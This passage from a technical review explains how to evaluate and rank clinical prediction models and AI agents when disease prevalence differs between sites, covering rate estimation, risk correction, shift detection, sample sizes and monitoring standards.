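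In the Boston data, the agent's advantage over other methods depended on the disease. Among intensive-care patients with a brain haemorrhage or a traumatic brain injury, its predictions from 12 hours of records had a higher AUROC than three standard severity scores calculated at 24 hours. The other six patient groups showed no clear difference. A unit that treats few such patients may therefore gain little accuracy by replacing its existing scores, although it would get predictions earlier.

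In *ResidencyRL*, Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026) trained Gemini 3.5 Flash in simulated consultations, with rewards for diagnosis, management, communication and documentation. They then compared the trained agent with the original model on AgentClinic and CRAFT-MD, two outside benchmarks of simulated cases that they had not used in training.

| Test | Original model | Trained agent |
|---|---|---|
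| AgentClinic, 215 cases based on exam questions | 81.4% | 85.6% |
| AgentClinic, 200 cases based on MIMIC-IV | 53.5% | 60.0% |
| CRAFT-MD, consultation, free answer | 58.1% | 62.8% |
| CRAFT-MD, consultation, multiple choice | 82.4% | 84.0% |
| CRAFT-MD, summary, multiple choice | 83.5% | 84.7% |
| CRAFT-MD, full description, free answer | 81.3% | 84.5% |
| CRAFT-MD, full description, multiple choice | 94.2% | 93.7% |

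The trained agent was ahead on six of the seven measures, but none of the differences was statistically significant on its own. It had also been ahead on most measures in tests resembling its training, so the ranking largely held. This is weak evidence about rankings in general, because the comparison covered only two models, one of them a further-trained version of the other.

The results also omit how common each disease was in the two benchmarks. In training, Liévin and colleagues sampled presenting complaints evenly across 81 conditions, so the agent encountered rare conditions as often as common ones. This trains it on dangerous diseases that it might otherwise seldom see, but could also lead it to overestimate how likely they are in ordinary practice. Without the benchmarks' disease mix, readers cannot tell from the agent's accuracy whether that happened.

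Accuracy also doesn't reflect the length of consultations. On the MIMIC-IV cases, the trained agent was 6.5 percentage points more accurate than the original model, but took an average of 15.8 turns instead of 11.2. If a score deducted more than 1.4% of the value of a correct diagnosis for each turn, the original model would rank first.

### Checklists built by agents

Agents can also help build a method that is then used without them. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar, 2026) describes AgentScore, in which language models propose yes-or-no rules and a program tests each rule on patient data. Another agent combines the rules that pass into a short checklist that a doctor can use at the bedside. The finished checklist is fixed, so the progression rate affects its results in the same way as those of any other prediction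 method.

Two of the tests used patients from outside the training source. One compared AgentScore's predictions of death in intensive care with those of SOFA and SAPS-I, two long-established severity scores. The other trained AgentScore on people with cystic fibrosis in Britain and tested it on people with the disease in Canada. It compared AgentScore with guidelines for lung transplants and a simple rule that flags anyone whose FEV₁, a measure of lung function, is below 30% of the predicted value. AgentScore had a higher AUROC than these alternatives in both tests.

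The results section does not give the death rates in these cohorts, so the size of any shift is unclear. AgentScore had the advantage of learning its rules from data for the task, whereas Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues changed only the thresholds of the established scores. The external comparison also omitted the other score-learning methods.

The ranking of those methods varied considerably across eight tasks tested on held-out patients from the same source. Of six score-learning methods, AgentScore had the highest average AUROC (0.71) and Optimal Checklists had the lowest (0.62), yet each ranked first on three tasks. The average is therefore a poor guide to which method would be best for a particular task, and the external tests do not compare AgentScore with Optimal Checklists.

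The example checklist for cystic fibrosis shows why a higher AUROC may not settle the choice. It gives one point for an FEV₁ of 50% or less, another for 30% or less, and others for a steep decline and for long courses of intravenous antibiotics. Two points count as high risk. Anyone below 30% gets two points, so the checklist flags everyone the simple rule flags, and usually some others. It therefore catches at least as many of the people who die, but also raises at least as many false alarms. Whether the checklist or the simple rule is better depends on the death rate and on how bad it is to miss someone who dies compared with raising a false alarm.

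### Test sets chosen for their outcomes

How researchers select test cases can also affect an agent's rank. Bao and colleagues asked three intensive-care doctors to predict deaths in 72 of the Boston cases. The agent's wrong predictions of death within 90 days made up 46% of this sample by design, compared with 26% of the full cohorts. On the selected cases, the agent's AUROC for death within 90 days was 0.628, lower than all three doctors'. After the cases were weighted back to their original proportions, its AUROC was 0.844, above one doctor's 0.822. The difference between the agent and that doctor was well within chance both before and after weighting. Still, selecting cases partly by the agent's mistakes was bound to make it look worse.

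Selection by outcome has a more predictable effect on PPV. The knee study OA-MAP used a test set of 50 progressors and 50 non-progressors. A method that flagged 40 of the progressors and 10 of the non-progressors in such a set would have a PPV of 80%. With the same sensitivity and specificity, its PPV would be 60% at the hospital, where 27% progress, and 31% at a general practice where 10% do.

An agent that treats everyone it flags needs the lower figure. With the costs in the scanning example, treatment is worthwhile only if a patient's risk is above 23%, so a PPV of 31% would be just enough to justify it. But the false positive rate was estimated from 10 false alarms among 50 people, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 33%. The PPV at the general practice would then be between 44% and 21%, and at the lower end, treating the flagged patients would be worse than leaving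 them untreated.

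## Checks to run before deployment

A clinic can run some checks before looking at any patient records, but others need hundreds of local patients with known outcomes. It makes sense to start with the checks that need the least data, because one of them may explain the whole difference between two cohorts.

### Comparing the cohorts on paper

The clinic in the running example reports that 47% of its patients get worse, compared with 27% at the hospital. Its staff should first find out how many years each figure covers. If the hospital's covers three years and the clinic's covers six, the longer follow-up could account for the whole gap, as in the earlier example with a constant yearly risk. The higher rate would then give the clinic no reason to doubt the hospital's ranking for three-year predictions.

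The definition of progression and the entry criteria need the same comparison. *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models* (Binuya, Engelhardt and colleagues, 2022) summarises 70 guidance papers, several of which recommend comparing patients' characteristics and outcome rates as a first step. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024) add a check on timing in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*. For example, a model meant for use before surgery cannot rely on measurements taken during it.

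Published papers often omit information a clinic needs for these checks. Collins, de Groot and colleagues (2014), in *External validation of multivariable prediction models*, reviewed tests of 120 models and found that developers had reported the ranges of continuous predictors for only 10. Without the ranges, a clinic can't tell when a model built on people aged 30 to 60 is being used on people aged 80. Of the 45 studies that only tested existing models, 17 deliberately used a different outcome definition from the original. Some comparisons are impossible because data are missing. For example, one of the three datasets in *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* did not include patients' race.

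### Estimating the local rate

If the clinic's records contain outcomes under the hospital's definition, its staff can calculate the progression rate by counting the past patients who progressed. With 141 progressors among 300 past patients, the rate is 47%, with a 95% interval from 41% to 53%. But a three-year outcome takes three years to observe, so this rate describes people who enrolled at least three years ago.

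A method's own flags can provide an estimate for current patients, with no outcomes at all. Counting the flags is not enough, as Igiraneza, Fraser and Hinch (2025), in *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy*, explain, because a classifier's errors bias the count. Method D, which catches 85% of progressors and wrongly flags 20% of non-progressors, flags 38% of the hospital's patients although only 27% progress. The share flagged is π × Se + (1 − π) × FPR, and solving for π gives:

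π = (share flagged − FPR) / (Se − FPR)

If D flags 506 of 1,000 new patients at the clinic, the estimated rate is (0.506 − 0.20)/(0.85 − 0.20), or 47%. The 95% interval again runs from about 41% to 53%, assuming that D's sensitivity and false positive rate come from the hospital's 270 progressors and 730 non-progressors. More unlabelled patients would narrow the interval, but even an unlimited number would leave a margin of about 4 percentage points on either side, because the hospital's figures for D are also estimates.

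The formula assumes that D has the same sensitivity and false positive rate at the clinic as at the hospital, as it would under a pure prevalence shift. If the clinic's progressors had fainter signs and D caught only 70% of them, it would flag 435 patients, and the formula would give 36% instead of 47%. Repeating the calculation with Method C is a quick test of the assumption. The two methods can agree even when the assumption is wrong, but if their rates differ by more than chance would explain, it is wrong for at least one of them.

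Zhang (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, describes two dominant approaches to this problem. One uses a method's error rates, as above, and the other, expectation-maximisation, uses its predicted risks. Expectation-maximisation corrects each patient's risk to the current estimate of the progression rate, takes the average corrected risk as the new estimate, and repeats until the estimate settles. Zhang's own method, which updates the estimate patient by patient, beat expectation-maximisation on images of handwritten digits and everyday objects, but these results don't show whether it would work better on patient data.

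Igiraneza and colleagues sort the scores into several bins instead of just flagged and unflagged. Their method uses labelled cases to estimate how often each class falls into each bin, then finds which class rates could have produced the counts among unlabelled cases. Its interval reflects the uncertainty in both datasets. They tested it on simulated data, product reviews and the resistance of HIV to antibodies. Its intervals became narrower than those of existing methods as the classifier improved and the labelled set grew relative to the unlabelled one. The method requires the scores within each class to have the same distribution in both datasets, but the findings behind those scores can differ.

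### Correcting the predicted risks

Once the clinic has a rate, it can correct each predicted risk using Bayes' rule. With p/(1 − p) as the odds of a risk p:

corrected odds = original odds × [π_new/(1 − π_new)] / [π_old/(1 − π_old)]

A risk of 0.40 has odds of 0.67. Moving from a progression rate of 27% to 47% multiplies all odds by 2.40, so these odds become 1.60, which is a corrected risk of 0.62. If the clinic's true rate is anywhere from 41% to 53%, the corrected risk is between 0.56 and 0.67. The clinic can keep its threshold of 25% for the corrected risks, which is the same as flagging everyone whose original risk was above 12%.

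The old rate in the formula is the progression rate to which the method's risks are calibrated, which is not always the hospital's rate. Flores and colleagues note that developers often train medical models on more balanced data than the models will be used on. If a method was trained on equal numbers of progressors and non-progressors, the old rate is 50%, and a risk of 0.40 becomes 0.37 at the clinic rather than 0.62.

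The correction is also valid only if the original risks were calibrated and only the prevalence has shifted. If the clinic's rate is higher only because its patients are older and have more old injuries, and the method already accounts for both, the original 0.40 may be right and the corrected 0.62 too high. No correction of this kind can change a probability of zero, because multiplying zero odds leaves them at zero. Iqbal and colleagues found cases in which Jev, the commercial decision model, gave the correct answer a probability of zero.

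### Re-scoring every method over a range of rates and costs

The hospital's held-out patients can now be reweighted to represent the clinic's. Flores and colleagues give each progressor a weight of π_new/π_old and each non-progressor a weight of (1 − π_new)/(1 − π_old), where π_old is the hospital's progression rate and π_new is the clinic's. If the clinic's rate is 47%, the weights are 1.74 and 0.73, so the hospital's 270 progressors count as 470 patients and its 730 non-progressors as 530. The evaluator corrects every method's risks to the new rate, applies a threshold, and adds up the weighted costs. The evaluator then repeats this for each plausible rate and cost ratio to find where the ranking of the methods changes.

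All methods must get their thresholds by the same rule. If a miss is k times as bad as a false alarm, the natural threshold on the corrected risks is 1/(1 + k), including for simple regressions and other baselines. Tuning only the new method can create a false advantage. In one case, an F1 gain vanished when Langseth and colleagues tuned the baseline too. The comparison should also include flagging everyone, flagging no one and the clinic's current practice.

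Some vendors supply only yes-or-no flags, which leaves no threshold to choose. Each pair of figures below shows the expected costs per patient at progression rates of 41% and 53% if C and D came in that form.

| A miss counts as | Method C | Method D | Flagging everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 false alarm | 0.19, 0.24 | 0.18, 0.17 | 0.59, 0.47 |
| 3 false alarms | 0.52, 0.66 | 0.30, 0.33 | 0.59, 0.47 |
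| 9 false alarms | 1.51, 1.93 | 0.67, 0.81 | 0.59, 0.47 |

D beats C at every progression rate and every weighting of misses against false alarms in the table, so uncertainty about the rate doesn't affect the choice between them. Whether to use D rather than no method depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If it is nine times as bad, the clinic would do better to flag everyone.

The range of rates should cover foreseeable changes as well as sampling error. Jaspers and colleagues list seasonal variation among the causes of prevalence shift, so a method for a respiratory disease may need testing at the disease's winter and summer rates. If a clinical decision agent's policy stays fixed as the rate changes, the evaluator can average the full cost per patient, including tests, within each class, then weight the two averages by each class's share of patients at a given rate.

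### Finding out what kind of shift has occurred

Re-scoring and risk correction both assume a pure prevalence shift, which can be partly tested with unlabelled images. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) describes a five-step procedure intended to separate a change in prevalence from a change in the images themselves, such as one caused by a new scanner. The procedure compares new images with a reference set from the data used to validate the model. This set contains up to 2,000 images, or 1,000 examinations of four images each for mammograms.

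1. Compare the model's predicted probabilities on the two sets. Separately, compare numerical summaries of the images, produced by a network that learned from images without labels. If neither comparison finds a significant difference, report no shift.
2. If there is a difference, estimate the disease rate in the new set from the model's probabilities.
3. Resample the reference set so that it has the estimated rate.
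4. Compare the image summaries again. If they no longer differ, attribute the shift to prevalence.
5. If they still differ, the images have changed. Compare the predicted probabilities again. If these differed before the resampling and now agree, report a mixed shift. Otherwise, report a change in the images alone.

Both comparisons are necessary because each misses changes that the other detects. Comparing predicted probabilities detected fewer than 5% of changes in the proportion of women among chest X-ray patients, while comparing image summaries detected fewer than half of the changes in prevalence.

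Roschewitz and colleagues tested the procedure on chest X-rays, mammograms and photographs of the retina, creating each shift by resampling. The table shows how often it gave the right answer, averaged over shifts of different sizes.

| What changed | New images | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 500 | 85% |
| Prevalence | 1,000 | 95% |
| Scanner or image source | 500 (1,000 for mammograms) | 89% |
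| Prevalence and sex ratio, RSNA chest X-rays | 1,000 | 97% |
| Prevalence and sex ratio, PadChest chest X-rays | 1,000 | 75% |
| Prevalence and scanner, PadChest chest X-rays | 1,000 | 77% |
| Prevalence and scanner, mammograms | 1,000 | 79% |
| Prevalence and image source, retinal photographs | 1,000 | 100% |

The results are weaker for mixed shifts, which Butler and colleagues consider the usual kind in healthcare. The estimate in step 2 may be part of the reason. If a new scanner raises all of a model's scores, the estimated disease rate rises too, and the procedure could report a mixed shift when only the scanner has changed. It also cannot distinguish a new scanner from a new population. Roschewitz and colleagues suggest adding records of age, sex and equipment to help tell these apart.

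It is useful to distinguish a prevalence shift from a change in the images because the remedies differ. A prevalence shift calls for the risk correction above, while a change in the images calls for adjusting the images or retraining the model. Roschewitz and colleagues warn that correcting for prevalence when the images have changed can badly damage calibration.

A detected shift may be harmless. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) altered the internal image summaries of two chest X-ray networks without changing any output. A monitor tracking the summaries raised an alarm in all six trials, and one tracking the outputs raised none. When the researchers then altered the images themselves in 30 ways, including blur, rotation and brightness, the summary monitor raised alarms in 97% of cases and the output monitor in 52%.

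The size of the change in predicted probabilities was a good guide to how much the networks' probability errors grew, but it predicted losses in AUROC or F1 less accurately than guessing the average loss. Both networks had AUROCs below the study's minimum of 0.75, but two better networks also showed that an alarm can occur without harm. An alarm of this kind is a reason to investigate but is not evidence that a model has become worse.

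### What unlabelled patients cannot show

Two explanations can fit the same unlabelled data but imply different progression rates. Suppose a sign on the X-ray is present in 60% of the hospital's progressors, 20% of its non-progressors and 31% of its patients overall. At the clinic, 39% of patients have the sign. If progressors and non-progressors each have the sign as often as they did at the hospital, 47% of the clinic's patients will progress. But if patients with and without the sign have the same risks as at the hospital, only 30% will. Collecting more unlabelled X-rays can't settle which explanation is true, because both predict the same X-rays.

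The same findings can also carry different risks in different cohorts. For example, knees with X-ray grade 2 progressed more often in MOST than in OAI. Castro and colleagues argue that if nothing can be assumed about how two datasets differ, a model's performance on the new one can be arbitrarily poor. Testing assumptions about those differences requires patients with known outcomes.

### How many labelled patients

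To compare methods, the clinic should run all of them on the same patients. Patients whom both methods classify correctly, or both wrongly, say nothing about which is more accurate. If d is the share of patients on whom exactly one method is right, and δ is the difference in accuracy, a 95% interval for the difference excludes zero when the number of patients is at least

n = 1.96² × (d − δ²) / δ²

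Under a pure prevalence shift, D is 3.8 percentage points more accurate than C at the clinic. If only D is right for 14.4% of patients and only C is right for 10.6%, then d is 25%, and testing both methods on the same patients takes about 660 patients (n). Testing them on separate groups would take about 830 patients per group.

Even 660 patients may be too few. If the true difference is 3.8 points, the observed difference will be smaller than that about half the time, and the interval will then include zero. The clinic needs about 1,350 patients for an 80% chance that the interval excludes zero.

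Comparing methods on expected cost can require far fewer patients. If a miss counts as three false alarms, D's expected cost at the clinic is 0.32 and C's is 0.59. Assuming their errors are independent, an observed difference of 0.27 would have an interval that excludes zero with about 100 patients. Sampling variation could make the observed difference smaller, so 200 patients would be needed for an 80% chance of such an interval. The difference is easier to detect on this measure because D's strength is avoiding misses, which matter most to the clinic.

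Binuya and colleagues report a rule of thumb that checking calibration requires at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without, though some guidance doubles both numbers. The clinic would reach 100 of each with about 213 patients, but a general practice where 10% of patients progress would need 1,000. Newer methods calculate the required sample size from how precise the estimates need to be.

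The same labelled patients can be used to recalibrate a method without assuming a pure prevalence shift. The clinic converts each predicted risk to log odds, L = ln[p/(1 − p)], and fits a logistic regression to its own outcomes:

corrected L = a + b × L

The intercept adjustment that removed much of the harm in the Tufts evaluations fixes b at 1 and estimates only a. The correction from 27% to 47% also uses b = 1, but its value of a, ln 2.40 or 0.87, is calculated from the two rates instead of estimated from patients' outcomes. An estimated b below 1 means that the method's high predicted risks were too high and its low ones too low. If adjusting a and b is not enough, Binuya and colleagues describe re-estimating the effect of each predictor and then adding new predictors, both of which need more data. The clinic should not score the method on the same patients it used for recalibration,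 unless it uses cross-validation.

### How certain is a rank?

With more than two methods, a paired bootstrap shows how much the ranking depends on which patients were in the test. The evaluator draws a sample of the same size from the clinic's patients, with replacement, keeping every method's predictions for each patient together. The evaluator then scores and ranks all the methods on that sample, and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of a method's ranks is its interval, such as first to third. If patients have several images each, the evaluator should draw patients, not images. If the clinic chose thresholds on these patients, the evaluator should choose them again in each repetition.

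With an observed lead of 3.8 points in accuracy, D would rank ahead of C in about 97% of samples of 660 patients and about 86% of samples of 200.

A method's share of first places depends on which other methods are in the comparison. Adding a near-copy of D could halve D's share without making D worse, so the clinic should also look at intervals for the differences in expected cost between methods. All the patients come from one clinic over one period, so these intervals don't account for how results might differ at another clinic or after a change in treatment.

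### External validation or repeated local validation?

Riley and colleagues consider external validation necessary for any prediction model. They want researchers to apply the finished model unchanged to patients who represent the intended population and setting, then measure calibration, discrimination and clinical usefulness. They think each good result in a different population makes it more likely that the model will be useful in places where it hasn't been tested.

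*All models are local* (Youssef, Pencina and colleagues, 2023) argues that external validation is insufficient and may be unnecessary. Researchers usually choose external datasets for convenience, and companies sell one model to many hospitals with different patients and ways of working. Many models also use inputs that reflect how a hospital delivers care. If a model that predicts readmissions worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, the paper argues, one would have to ask how that was possible.

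One proposal is to test a model at every site before use, first on past records and then in "silent mode", in which the software makes predictions that staff don't see. The hospital would then fine-tune the model on the results and repeat the tests for as long as it uses the model.

Much of this dispute is about terminology, since a test on the clinic's own patients satisfies both sides. Riley and colleagues also criticize the use of datasets chosen for convenience, and say that a validation study has little value unless it represents the population where the model will be used. The two sides do disagree about how much weight to give a good result from elsewhere, and about whether a model should stay fixed.

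A rough calculation can help a clinic decide whether to rely more on its own test or on results from other hospitals. Suppose a model's average AUROC at those hospitals is exactly 0.80, and true AUROCs vary between settings with a standard deviation of 0.05, close to what Van Leeuwen and colleagues found for heart disease models. The average then predicts the clinic's AUROC with a standard error of 0.05. A local test on 80 patients, 38 of whom progress, has about the same standard error, while one on 200 patients has a standard error of 0.03. A clinic with 30 labelled patients should therefore rely more on results from elsewhere, while one with several hundred should rely more on its own.

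Silent mode also works better for diseases whose outcomes appear quickly. A hospital can check sepsis predictions within days, but the knee clinic would wait three years for its first results. The clinic's only practical source of local outcomes is its past records, which may describe outdated care. Youssef and colleagues acknowledge that a hospital without data might want to rely on a model validated in a similar population, but they argue that there is no validated measure of similarity and that two hospitals with similar patients can have very different equipment and procedures.

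Each fine-tuning update produces a new model, so when updates are frequent, rankings from earlier comparisons may no longer hold.

### Reporting standards, regulation and monitoring

The main reporting standard for prediction models is a 27-item checklist that Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, published to replace a 2015 version. Several items match the checks above. Researchers should:

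- identify differences between the development and evaluation data in setting, eligibility, outcome and predictors
- compare the distributions of important predictors and of the outcome in the two datasets
- justify the sample size
- give confidence intervals for performance
- describe any recalibration, including after training on artificially balanced classes

The checklist covers only reporting, not how to evaluate a model. It has no item for scores at other progression rates or for uncertainty in ranks, so a clinic may be unable to tell from a fully compliant study which method suits it.

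Regulators focus more on what happens after deployment. According to Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) emphasises continuing evaluation of medical software, including statistically valid monitoring in real use. The risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology also stresses monitoring. Practice is far behind, and Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after deployment. In *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models*, Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for the British regulator, the MHRA, review when gradual drift becomes significant.

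Dolin and colleagues propose monitoring with a series of statistical tests. A hospital first tests whether its patients' data have changed. If they have, it tests whether performance has fallen by more than a margin agreed in advance, such as 5 percentage points of accuracy, and then looks for the groups of patients affected. The performance test needs recent outcomes, which are often late or missing. To monitor a ranking, the clinic would also have to keep running the second-ranked method, C, in the background, because a fall in D's accuracy doesn't show that C is now better.

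Researchers often seem to skip even basic checks. Of the 78 validation studies from 2010 that Collins, de Groot and colleagues reviewed, only 31 compared or discussed the characteristics of the development and validation cohorts. Two thirds did not report calibration, and 48% of the validation datasets had fewer than 100 patients with the outcome. Of the 33 studies that both developed and tested a model, 26 did not compare it with an existing one.

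*Prediction Models for In-Hospital Delirium Using Routinely Collected Electronic Health Record Data* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in 29 newer studies of delirium, a state of sudden confusion. Fifteen reported calibration, 12 reported discrimination on external patients, and three reported decision curves, which show net benefit across thresholds. More complex models did not consistently beat regressions or simple rules.
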